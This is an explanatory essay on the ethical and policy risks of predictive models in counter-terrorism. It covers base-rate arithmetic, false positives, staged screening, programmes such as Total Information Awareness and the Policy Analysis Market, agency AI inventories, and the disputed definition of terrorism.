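# Ethical and policy risks of using predictive models in counter-terrorism intelligence

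## What the models predict and how agencies use the results

Predictive models in counter-terrorism are computer programs that use past records to estimate where terrorist attacks may happen or who may carry them out. Some apply simple formulas or lists of rules, while others use machine learning to derive their own rules from examples. Intelligence services, border agencies, police forces and armies use them to sort more travel records, messages, tips and images than any staff could review. Preventing attacks has always involved some prediction, but investigators used to work outwards from known suspects. According to *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, software lets them also analyse the activity of much of a population, looking for people nobody had suspected.

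Attackers who act alone have increased the demand for predictive models. In *Artificial or Human*, a study of Israeli practice, Ganor (2019) explains that older intelligence methods relied on intercepting people who shared a plan, or on noticing them while they bought weapons and trained. A lone attacker who uses a kitchen knife or the family car may not share a plan, buy weapons or train. But many post online beforehand, so Israel's services began analysing social media in bulk.

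Using predictive models in counter-terrorism carries four main risks. Terrorists are so rare that a model may flag a great many innocent people for each terrorist it identifies. Analysts and officials may trust a model's output more than the model's track record justifies. If the model and its data are secret, there may be no one accountable for a mistake, and the person it harms may have no way to contest it. Agencies may also focus suspicion on particular religious, ethnic or migrant communities, whose members then face searches, delays and fear.

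### Events and persons, patterns and subjects

An event forecast predicts that an attack will occur in a given place and period. Lowrance and Pfaff, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, describe something close to one from Burkina Faso. The data company Fraym used vaccination rates as a proxy for how well the state functioned in each area, and from them identified areas vulnerable to attack. The forecast did not identify individuals. Lowrance and Pfaff add that with enough data Fraym could accurately predict which areas would fall under terrorist control, though their source for this is the company's own blog.

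A person score is a number or flag that indicates how likely a named person is to be, or become, a terrorist. The Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System, which screened American airline passengers in 2001, produced a crude score that only marked some passengers for extra checks.

A subject-based search starts with a person already under suspicion and follows links outward. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, illustrate it with the attacks of 11 September 2001. By that August the US authorities already suspected two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and had reason to think they were in the country. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. He and another hijacker booked flights with the same address and the same Visa card. A third gave an address of al-Hazmi's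 when he applied for a Florida identity card, and two more rented a Maryland hotel room where al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar joined them. These records could have led investigators from the two suspects to four more hijackers. Jonas and Harper concede that it takes hindsight to imagine investigators catching all 19.

A pattern-based search looks through many people's data for matches to a profile, rather than starting with a suspect. The main American example is the Automated Targeting System, run by US Customs and Border Protection. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* of January 2017 describes it as a tool that compares travellers and cargo with law enforcement and intelligence data. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the profiles come from rules that border and airport security officials write using police data, classified intelligence and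 "patterns of suspicious activity". The rules are meant to capture behaviour that marks a traveller as a higher risk, for offences ranging from carrying banned farm produce to terrorism.

Pattern-based searches usually produce scores for individual people, but they don't have to. American intelligence officials reported in 2016 and 2017 on the Mercury Research Program, which tried to detect shifts in communications before events such as terrorist attacks. They said it did not generate anyone's identity. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, includes the programme in its *Data Mining Whitepaper* (2025), a critical review of government reports.

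### Counting the errors

Suppose that a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are true cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that involve an actual attacker or attack, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A false positive is an innocent person (or, in an event forecast, a day without an attack) that the model flags. A false negative is an attacker or attack that the model misses. In this example there are 90 false positives and 20 false negatives.

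The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the people flagged in this table are innocent, so a 10% false positive rate does not mean that one flagged person in ten is innocent. Real base rates in terrorism are far below the table's 10%, and precision falls with the base rate even if the other two rates hold steady.

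Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it becomes a flag. A lower cut-off flags more true cases and more innocent people. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The model in the table has only two possible outputs, flag or no flag. It flags the true case but not the innocent person with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It gives both the same output with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and half of those ties count as correct, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. This calculation does not use the base rate. If the 900 innocent people became 900,000 and the model still flagged a tenth of them, the AUROC would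 remain 0.85, but precision would drop below one in a thousand.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 districts a 5% chance of an attack, about ten should be attacked. A model can rank districts well and still be badly calibrated. For example, doubling a set of small, well-calibrated probabilities would make them too high but would not change the ranking or the AUROC.

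All of these measures require knowing the truth about each case, which agencies rarely do in counter-terrorism. They may learn of an attacker the model missed only when he attacks, and an innocent person can rarely prove that he was never going to attack. Testers can use records of known terrorists, but the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (2008) points out that success on such records may only reaffirm the existing profile. It does not show that the model would find a suspect who behaves differently.

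### From a map to a strike

The mildest use of a prediction is a map for planners, such as one that shades the districts of Burkina Faso by risk. In a stronger use, commanders send extra patrols to the places a model flags, as in predictive policing of ordinary crime.

The first step that affects individuals is a closer look by an analyst, which the FBI applies to tips from the public. The Department of Justice's AI inventory lists a tool named "Complaint lead value probability", part of the bureau's Threat Intake Processing System. Every tip gets a "lead value" so that examiners see the most threatening ones first, according to a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. The tool scores tips rather than people, but the score helps decide whom the FBI looks at first. Patel, the bureau's director, credits this triage with stopping a school massacre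 in North Carolina, though by his own account a member of the public had already reported the threat and the software moved the tip up the queue.

A watchlist entry lasts longer and has more serious consequences, since it can bring searches and detention at airports and borders. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025), from the federal board that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, records that Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the list with helping to arrest terrorists. It also records that entries are hard to contest because the grounds are often classified. A commentary on Just Security gives some figures from the board's review. The government removed roughly a third of the 268 listed Americans who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, and 40% of the people whom screeners first flagged as possible matches turned out to be someone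 else. These figures do not measure the accuracy of any predictive model, because the people who complain are not a random sample, some removals may reflect new information, and a mistaken match is a confusion of identities. They do give some idea of how much error remains at a stage when it can affect a person's travel.

Detention and lethal strikes are the most serious actions agencies can take using a model's results. The public learned of SKYNET, an American system, through leaked documents, and of Lavender, an Israeli one, through press investigations.

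A planner could accept a 10% false positive rate that would be unconscionable in a targeting system, because the harm from an error depends on how an agency uses the prediction. If the 90 false positives in the table are districts on a map, planners waste some time and money. If they are people whose files an analyst opens, 90 people lose some privacy, probably without ever knowing. People wrongly put on a watchlist may miss flights for years, those wrongly detained lose their liberty, and nobody can correct the mistake after a strike.

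The value of a correct flag also depends on what happens next. On 11 September the airline prescreening system selected ten of the 19 hijackers, a recall of 53%, which is high for such a rare kind of passenger. Lowrance and Pfaff recount that selection meant only that staff kept the men's luggage off the aircraft until they had boarded. Such mild consequences protect innocent passengers who are flagged, but that morning they also made the ten correct flags useless. The Chatham House paper accepts the automated analysis of some public data in principle and calls for legal limits on the interventions that follow. This is the right emphasis, although the paper does not specify how strong a prediction must be before each intervention.

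### Two cancelled programmes

The idea of searching a whole population's records for terrorists became publicly controversial with Total Information Awareness, later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 to develop it. The Congressional Research Service describes three strands of work: machine translation, software to help analysts collaborate across agencies, and tools to search vast amounts of data for patterns suggesting terrorist activity, with privacy controls built in. The data might include visa applications, car rentals and airline ticket purchases. DARPA insisted that it was building prototypes and would use only data that the government could lawfully obtain.

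Opposition grew quickly after the office's director, John Poindexter, presented the project in August 2002. Poindexter was a retired admiral best known for his alleged role in the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s, and the project's logo showed an all-seeing eye looking down on the globe. Congress barred funding for the programme as a whole in September 2003, but the same law let unspecified components continue in the classified defence budget, with restrictions on analysing information about US citizens. Jonas and Harper cite a *National Journal* report of February 2006 that some of the research had moved to a group linked to the National Security Agency, so part of the work probably continued in secret.

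Poindexter's office also housed an experiment in event forecasting, the Policy Analysis Market. Traders were to buy and sell contracts on political events, and the prices would combine their knowledge into a forecast. Hanson, who helped design the market, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The market would have covered eight Middle Eastern nations, with quarterly predictions of each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth. Traders could also have bet on combinations of events, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Individual bets would not have exceeded a few tens of dollars.

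On 28 July 2003 two senators complained that the Pentagon was about to let people bet on terrorist attacks, and the project was cancelled the next day. Hanson calls the charge false, and the main contracts support him, but the project's publicity had given grounds for it. By his account, the website's sample screen included the assassination of Yasser Arafat, and one planned market was on Western casualties from terrorism. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the press release that ended the wider research programme, described the programme's purpose as using markets to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". In it, DARPA's director named two difficulties. Adversaries might manipulate the prices, and traders might stay away once the authorities began preventing the attacks that the market forecast. The second difficulty also applies to other forecasting methods, because a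 forecast that leads to successful prevention will later look like a false alarm.

### What agencies acknowledge, and what stays secret

Most public information about current American use comes from the AI inventories that federal agencies must publish each year. The Department of Homeland Security listed 238 uses for 2025, of which 86 were in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department rated 35 of those 86 as "high impact", the official label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. One high-impact entry in the department's *AI Use Case Inventory* is a border agency tool that analyses social media and other open sources for threats. An officer reviews the results, and the department states that the output is never the sole basis for action.

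FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice listed 315 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 114 of them high-impact. One uses machine learning to look for "atypical" airline routes or passenger movements. This is clearly a pattern-based search, but it belongs to the firearms and explosives bureau, which is not a counter-terrorism agency. The number of FBI uses on the list rose from 19 to 50 in a year. Most entries are vague, and FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, who found it extremely difficult to tell how good the tools are or who tests them.

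French law explicitly provides for a pattern-based search by the intelligence services. The technique, known as "the algorithm", automatically processes communications data to detect signs of a terrorist threat. According to a French Senate report, parliament introduced it on trial in July 2015 and made it permanent in July 2021, and a Constitutional Council decision of 12 June 2025 has made it necessary to revise the law.

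However, the American inventories are a poor guide to counter-terrorism. Many entries have nothing to do with prediction, and the agencies that matter most are absent. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes any AI that agencies use within the intelligence community or as part of a national security system. The law enforcement entries are also incomplete. The Justice Department withheld some information under what it called "recognized information sharing restrictions", according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer put the number of approved uses at 139, compared with 50 in the published list. The bureau said the rest will appear in the next annual inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), so the gap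 may be largely due to timing. That does not explain why the FBI had completed none of the required risk-management steps for its nine disclosed high-impact uses when it published the list.

An older law, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007, directly covers pattern-based search. Congress passed it with Total Information Awareness in mind. The Act, now in *§ 2000ee–3* of the U.S. Code, requires an agency that looks for patterns "indicative of terrorist or criminal activity" to describe the programme, its data and its effectiveness in a yearly public report. Classified details go into an annex for congressional committees, and subject-based searches are exempt.

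EPIC reviewed 29 of these reports. The latest from Homeland Security covers 2020 and 2021, and the latest from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, goes up to 2023. The Director's office left the Mercury Research Program out of its formal reporting because, it said, the program identified no individuals. EPIC objects that the Act covers patterns of terrorist activity whether or not a search produces names. The Act's reference to activity "on the part of any individual or individuals" gives the office's position some support, but EPIC's reading is better because the Act doesn't require a search to identify anyone. On effectiveness, EPIC found mostly unsupported claims. Homeland Security wrote two sentences about one system, FALCON-DARTTS, and called it "helpful as an investigative tool". An agency that files nothing faces no penalty, and one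 that reports only in confidence need not disclose that it has reported. When EPIC asked the Drug Enforcement Administration for its reports, the agency refused to acknowledge whether any existed.

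## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Agencies disclose little about how well their models perform, but outsiders can use Bayes' rule to calculate how well a model would have to perform to be useful. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Here, it gives the probability that a person is a terrorist, given that a model has flagged them.

### From base rate to precision

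Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, and suppose that the model screens N people. Of the b × N terrorists among them, it flags r × b × N. Of the (1 − b) × N innocent people, it flags f × (1 − b) × N. Precision follows from these two numbers, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With a base rate of 10%, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the share of flags that are correct is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, which matches the earlier table of 1,000 people.

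The rule is often easier to use with odds. Before screening, the odds that someone is a terrorist are b to (1 − b), and a flag multiplies them by r ÷ f. In the earlier table, odds of 1 to 9 became 8 to 9. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, a flag that multiplies them by 1,000 still leaves them at 1 to 100.

Taipale (2007) gave the US Senate an example with almost exactly these numbers in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Taipale ran a research centre on security technology and was defending data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. In his example, 3,000 of 300 million people are terrorists, and a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) is right 99.9% of the time about both terrorists and innocent people. It flags 2,997 terrorists but also 299,997 innocent people, so its precision is about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false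 positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, which is the base rate.

Accuracy figures can hide this problem because accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a model labels correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate in Taipale's population, because it would mislabel only the 3,000 terrorists.

Critics of data mining have published many versions of the same calculation. Jonas and Harper cite one by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, in which a 99% accurate search for the 19 hijackers of 11 September flags about three million Americans. The security technologist Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, counts events instead of people. He assumes a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events, about a year's worth for the United States, of which ten belong to terrorist plots. A 1% false positive rate then produces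 a billion false alarms for every plot the system uncovers. Many of those alarms would concern the same people, so the number of people under suspicion would be much smaller.

Munk (2017) reviews the literature in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* and concludes that such algorithms do not work. Munk considers the ratio in the title possible, and it depends heavily on the base rate. A model with near-perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate would produce that ratio if there were one terrorist for every ten million people, or about 30 in the United States. In Taipale's population, which has 100 times as many terrorists per head, the same model would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each terrorist. These figures are hypothetical because nobody knows the true base rate, but in every scenario about 99% or more of the flags are wrong.

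### Too few attacks to learn from

The examples above assume that a 99% or 99.9% accurate model exists. Jonas and Harper argue that nobody could build one. Banks train their fraud detectors on many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution, so a model has no stable pattern to learn.

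Jonas and Harper's main illustration is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, drew up in the days after 11 September. Asher searched records on people in America for characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, with ethnicity and religion among the main ones. The first pass produced 32,000 names. He eventually picked out 1,200 people as the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate above 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the names were wrong. The false positive rate in the strict sense, which is the share of all innocent Americans who were wrongly picked out, was only about 0.0004%.

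Asher's list of 1,200 names included five hijackers, while a random list of the same length would almost certainly have included none. But he made the list after the attack, when he already knew what sort of men had carried it out, so it does not show that he could have found them beforehand. Even with that advantage, he missed 14 of the 19.

The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that a learning program needs many correctly labelled examples of each class it must distinguish. Airport baggage scanning can supply them because passengers often pack forbidden items, sometimes by accident, and an inspector can open the bag to check. Counter-terrorism has few true cases, and investigators can't confirm a person's intentions with a similar inspection. The report's expert committee knew of no dataset that covered both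 terrorists and a varied group of other people and labelled them all correctly.

It considered several ways to fill the gap, all of them flawed. Analysts could label tens of thousands of real files, but would find hardly any terrorists among them. Agencies could count people with weaker links to terrorism as true cases, but a model trained on them would flag more innocent people. Programmers could also add fictitious terrorists. A model trained on labels based on analysts' judgement learns to imitate the analysts and will probably miss any plot they would not have recognised.

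One alternative is to look for anything unusual, without relying on examples. The National Research Council expected little from this, because innocent people often do unusual things, such as travelling to new places, withdrawing large sums and phoning strangers. The more kinds of behaviour a system considers, the more people stand out. If it tracks 50 unrelated habits and flags the most unusual 1% of people on each, it will flag about 39% of the population at least once.

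*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) explains that collecting more data about each person can also make learning harder. Each extra variable increases the number of possible combinations, so the program needs more examples to tell which ones are meaningful, a problem called the "curse of dimensionality". With many variables and few terrorists, the terrorists will share some traits by chance. If the handful of known attackers happen to have large feet, a program may learn that shoe size predicts terrorism. Such a model performs well on the people it learned from and badly on everyone else, which is called overfitting. SKYNET was clearly at risk of this because it had data on only seven known terrorists, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*.

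Verhelst and colleagues also want training data to contain equal numbers of terrorists and other people, though no real population is split that way. The imbalance is a smaller problem than the shortage of examples, because a programmer can give each rare case more weight. But extra weight adds no information about how the next attacker will behave. Agencies could add people from watchlists to the training data, but these lists include many people who are not threats, and the model would learn those mistakes.

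The National Research Council concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It also found little evidence that agencies had effectively evaluated the programs they were running. But the council thought that searching for patterns known from earlier plots could help analysts decide where to look, as long as nobody was arrested, searched or denied a right because of a match alone.

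### The case for screening in stages

Taipale accepts the arithmetic but says it applies to a system no competent designer would build. The critics imagine a single yes-or-no test, applied once to the whole population, with serious consequences for everyone it flags. Taipale would use a flag only as a reason to look further.

For that purpose, the relevant measure is lift, the factor by which true cases are more common among flagged people than in the population. In his example the lift is nearly 1,000. Investigators would find one terrorist in every 100,000 people if they checked at random, but about one in 100 if they checked only flagged people. A precision of 1% may be good enough if the check takes few resources and is harmless. Lift can't be used to decide how much harm to innocent people is worth accepting to avoid missing an attacker, which is a moral question.

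Taipale also relies on four technical improvements. A model can rank people by score instead of dividing them into two classes, so that investigators start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Screening can proceed in stages, with more intrusive checks only for people whom earlier ones flagged. Links between people can reveal group members whose own records look ordinary. And programs can learn to recognise activities that often precede an attack, such as identity theft or weapons purchases, which provide many more examples than attacks do.

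He draws his evidence from two technical papers. *Multi-Stage Classification* (Senator, 2005) examines the trade-offs in moving from cheap tests to more accurate and expensive ones. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) presents a simulation of ranking and links. DARPA partly funded the simulation while developing Total Information Awareness. The researchers said they were neither defending nor attacking any particular system.

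The simulation had 1,000 groups of five people, each with a 2% chance of being a terrorist cell, so a typical run had about 100 terrorists among 5,000 people. Each person received a random score. Terrorists scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), but the two sets of scores overlapped considerably. Each person also had four links to others, and each link had a 50% chance of staying inside the person's own group.

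In a second round, the program replaced each person's score with the average of their own score and those of everyone linked to them. An innocent person whose score was high by chance was usually linked to people with low scores, so averaging lowered it. A terrorist's low score usually rose, because some of the people linked to them were also terrorists. The second round did better than the first at every possible cut-off, and the improvement was greater when more of the links were within groups.

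Jensen and colleagues then tried collecting less data. The program gathered links only for the 2% of people with the highest first-round scores and for those connected to them. The ranking became less accurate, but the program needed complete records for only about 10% of people, which would still be 30 million in a country of 300 million.

The simulation shows that links can improve a ranking, but not that the improved ranking would be precise enough to use, because the researchers measured success with the AUROC and similar curves, which ignore the base rate. Their base rate was 2%, or one in 50, while according to the paper even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists below one in 10,000 Americans.

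If the cut-off catches half of the terrorists, the first round in Jensen and colleagues' main set-up flags 6.7% of innocent people. A rough calculation from the same settings puts the second round at about 3%. That more than halves the false alarms, but at Taipale's base rate it would still leave about 6,000 innocent people for each terrorist flagged. Ranking alone would not solve the problem either. If the first-round model scored 300 million people, even the person at the top of the list would typically have only about a 2% chance of being a terrorist. Jensen and colleagues offered their model only as an illustration, and a more accurate one would produce fewer false alarms.

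### When two stages make the same mistake

Adding a second screening stage can greatly improve precision if its errors are independent of the first stage's. Suppose that everyone flagged in Taipale's example goes through a second test, also 99.9% accurate, and that innocent people who failed the first test are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. The second test would flag about 300 of the 299,997 innocent people and 2,994 of the 2,997 terrorists, raising precision from 1% to 91%.

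Now suppose some of the innocent people look suspicious to both tests for the same reason. The second test flags all of them again, and it still flags 0.1% of the other innocent people.

| Share of first-stage false positives that the second stage is bound to repeat | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 91% |
| 1% | 3,300 | 48% |
| 10% | 30,300 | 9% |
| 50% | 150,000 | 2% |
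| All | 300,000 | 1% |

If the two tests share even 1% of their mistakes, about half of the final flags are wrong. If they share 50%, the second test adds very little. The case for screening in stages therefore depends on how independent the errors are, and independence is hard to achieve when the stages use related data.

A man whose parents live in a war zone may be flagged by a model of bank transfers because he sends them money, and by a model of call records because he telephones them. The two models use different databases, but one innocent fact explains both flags. An error in the records can also cause several false flags. The National Research Council warns that matching records across databases often merges two people's details into one file. If a merged file gives an innocent woman a suspect's travel history, that history will count against her at every stage that uses the file.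 Two models trained on the same faulty watchlist will also tend to make the same mistakes.

A second stage of screening works best when it examines a different kind of evidence from the first. Jonas and Harper give the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Given to all 300 million Americans, the test would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Jonas and Harper are concerned about the unnecessary biopsies, but a biopsy is also a good second stage because it examines the tissue itself, so it is unlikely to repeat the first test's mistake. An inspector who opens a suitcase has a similar advantage, but an analyst who reads more records about a stranger's travel and friendships usually does not, because records don't directly show intentions.

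Jensen and colleagues, who support staged screening, assumed that first-round errors were unrelated to who was linked to whom, but they call this assumption "almost certainly false" in many cases. Members of a family or congregation share many traits other than guilt or innocence, so a model that wrongly flags one of them may wrongly flag the others. Averaging their scores will then make the whole group look more suspicious.

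Critics sometimes treat errors as independent too, which exaggerates the number of people affected. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, warned Congress that monthly screening with a 99.9% accurate system could wrongly identify as many as three million Americans a year. Jensen and colleagues reply that this figure may be up to ten times too high because it counts each month's errors as new people, when a model would mostly flag the same people every month. They are right, but if the same people keep failing the test, repeating it will not clear them.

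A further defence is to start with a smaller and riskier population. *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (Senator, 2009) describes a system that first selects 5% of the population, among whom terrorists are ten times as common as in the whole population. Two independent stages then screen this group, with accuracies of 99% and 99.9%. In Taipale's population, the selected group has 15 million people, including 1,500 of the 3,000 terrorists. The two stages leave about 1,484 terrorists and 150 innocent people, so precision is again 91%.

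The other 1,500 terrorists never enter the screening. Senator deals with this by following links from the terrorists whom the system finds, and claims only that it would detect almost all groups "of reasonable size". That is plausible on his assumptions. If each member of a five-person cell has about an even chance of detection, independently of the others, the system has a 97% chance of finding at least one. Someone working alone has only about an even chance of being detected.

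After the Senate hearing, Jonas's co-author Harper (2007) replied to Taipale in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*. He calls choosing a high-risk population a form of cheating, because researchers who start with one have assumed part of the answer. The objection is strong when the starting point is the general public, since someone must then know in advance which 5% to choose. It is much weaker when an agency starts with people already in a lawfully collected intelligence database, because there is already some reason to suspect them. Senator considers pattern analysis likely to be useful in this case.

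Harper also points out that the first stage harms innocent people, even if a later one clears them. In the example with two independent tests, only 300 innocent people remain at the end, but the agency has collected further data on 300,000. Taipale would reduce this harm by hiding names during early screening and requiring legal approval before analysts see more. That would limit the intrusion, though the second stage would still need more data about each person.

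Harper's last objection is that if the method needs links to known terrorists to succeed, then following those links is what works, and the pattern search adds little. Senator comes close to agreeing. He writes that following connections from known suspects "matters more" than patterns do, and that pattern-based prediction is unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening, for the reasons Jonas and Harper gave. The remaining dispute is over using patterns at later stages, on people who are already under some suspicion. The base rate is higher in that group, so a smaller share of alarms should be false. But Taipale himself said that real systems needed more research, and a simulation that assumes independent errors cannot show how many errors real stages share.

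### Precursor crimes and attackers who adapt

Training models on the activities that precede attacks partly answers the objection that there are too few attacks to learn from. Taipale's list of these activities includes identity theft, money transfers, front businesses, weapons purchases and the surveillance of targets. Some of these are common enough for a program to learn from, and he proposes combining several detectors, each trained on one activity. The National Research Council gives a similar example of a group of acquaintances who each buy a harmless amount of a chemical but together have enough to do serious damage.

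Because terrorists are rare, even a program that detects identity theft perfectly will mostly find ordinary thieves. Requiring several activities at once removes many of them, but fraud gangs also combine false identities, front companies and unusual transfers, so the detectors will often wrongly flag the same people. Senator acknowledges that such activities are mostly legitimate, and says only that certain combinations may justify collecting more information. The approach also does little to detect lone attackers who need none of these preparations.

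Terrorists can also change their behaviour once they know what a system flags. A group may send members who don't fit the profile, avoid contacts that leave records, or choose another method. The system then misses more attackers, and its precision falls because innocent people have no reason to change and the false alarms continue. If adaptation cut recall in Taipale's example from 99.9% to 50%, the model would flag 1,500 terrorists and the same 300,000 innocent people, and precision would halve to about 0.5%. The agency might not notice, since the model would still perform well on records of past terrorists.

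Taipale replies that evasion takes effort and can itself attract attention. When British forces set up roadblocks during operations against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid the roadblocks. Senator adds that a group forced to abandon a proven method must try something new, which is more likely to fail, and a complicated new plan usually involves more people and more contact with outsiders. The National Research Council also saw value in forcing terrorists to use unproven methods. These are good reasons to keep looking for known patterns of attack, even though such a search gives little indication of how many innocent people it will flag.

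These methods apply mainly to organised groups. Jensen and colleagues say that theirs would offer almost no advantage against terrorists who have no contact with one another, and Senator considers the problem of lone attackers the most serious criticism. He writes that a capable individual with a new method will probably escape detection. The best defences, in his view, are tighter controls on dangerous materials and efforts to reduce the motivation for terrorism, neither of which requires predicting who the attacker will be.

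## What counts as terrorism, and when a prediction justifies action

People who agree on all the data can still disagree about which past cases to label as terrorism and how probable a threat must be before the agency acts. Somebody has to make the first decision before the model is trained and the second once it is running. The calculations so far were based on the assumption that each person either is or is not a terrorist and that the only difficulty is finding out which, which leaves out these disagreements.

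### A disputed label

In *Construct Validity in Automated Counter Terrorism Analysis* (*Philosophy of Science*), Yee argues that predictive models rely on a concept of terrorism that is unsettled and depends on values. He cites a review of more than 100 definitions, which found that they shared at most one element, violence. The Global Terrorism Database, which most researchers use to train their models, covers only non-state actors. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state actors killed civilians nearly twice as often as non-state actors did, so excluding state actors leaves out most of those killings. A 2014 Saudi law defined terrorism more broadly, to include calls for atheist thought.

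Two people may agree on every detail of a bombing and still disagree about whether it was terrorism, because one of them thinks the cause was legitimate. Whoever labels the training data has to take a side, and the model then applies that judgement to everyone it scores.

Yee applies three tests from the philosophy of measurement for "constructs", which are ideas, such as a person's intelligence, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer.

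Construct legitimacy means that a concept is sound enough to use at all. Yee thinks terrorism usually fails this test, because the word covers several kinds of violence and the people affected do not agree on which ones. The Congolese killings, for example, are terrorism under some definitions but not others. A narrower concept can pass, such as al-Qaeda operatives proven to have committed violent acts.

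A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with other measures that researchers already accept. For example, if tests of mathematical and spatial reasoning both reflect intelligence, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. As an example of failure, Yee cites two terrorism models that used similar satellite data and the same definition of terrorism, but one was much more successful than the other.

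A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Yee imagines a model trained on the original meaning of "terrorism", the French revolutionary government's violence against its own people. It would miss present-day attacks by non-state groups. The meaning can also change quickly. At the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026, campaign groups objected that the United States was killing suspected drug traffickers in the name of fighting "narco-terrorism", according to Fuhrer (2026), in *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*. If an agency adds traffickers to its definition, a model trained on jihadist records no longer measures what the agency means by "terrorism".

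The two models are weaker evidence of poor criterion validity than Yee says, because they predict different things. One, by Khan and colleagues, predicted the type of weapon used in an attack, with a reported accuracy of 95%. The other, by Python, predicted where attacks would happen, with a false positive rate as high as 21%. Good predictions of weapon type do not conflict with poor predictions of location, and an accuracy is not comparable with a false positive rate. Two models would be evidence of poor criterion validity if they forecast the same events under the same definition but ranked the same districts differently.

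The database gives Yee a better argument. Nearly half of the attacks it records from 2002 to 2019 have unknown perpetrators. This is a serious gap for models that score individuals, because they cannot learn the traits of attackers whom nobody identified, and those attackers may differ from the ones who were caught. The gap matters less for event forecasts, which can use the date, place and weapon. Even so, the database's definition of terrorism requires a non-state actor with a political, economic, religious or social goal. When nobody knows who planted a bomb, the person who codes the entry has to infer both that the attacker was a non-state actor and that they had such a goal.

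Some philosophers think terrorism can be defined. *Counter-Terrorism* (Miller, Henschke and Feltes, 2021), a collection of essays on ethics, includes a definition with four conditions. State or non-state actors must use violence to seriously harm people who are not combatants, human rights violators or violent revolutionaries. The violence must be of a kind that ought to be a crime. The actors must intend it to terrorise a group for a political purpose, and they must rely on publicity to spread the fear. This definition is far more precise than those in most laws, although the second condition is openly a moral judgement.

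Two more proposals appeared in 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Defining terrorism* (2026) limits the term to serious violence, or a credible threat of it, against civilians and other non-combatants. The violence or threat must have a political, ideological or religious purpose and aim to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organisation. Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, would leave out religious motives because naming them stigmatises believers. Fuhrer reports that governments broadly agreed with Saul on the need for a precise definition, but the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted it to exclude the legitimate struggle of people under occupation.

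A precise definition is therefore possible, but there is no sign of agreement on one. An agency working under a single statute can label its data consistently, and Yee accepts that models may be permissible where they are isolated from other agencies' data. His objection is much stronger when countries pool their records. The choice of definition also affects which features predict the label. If the definition includes a religious motive, religion will predict the label partly for that reason.

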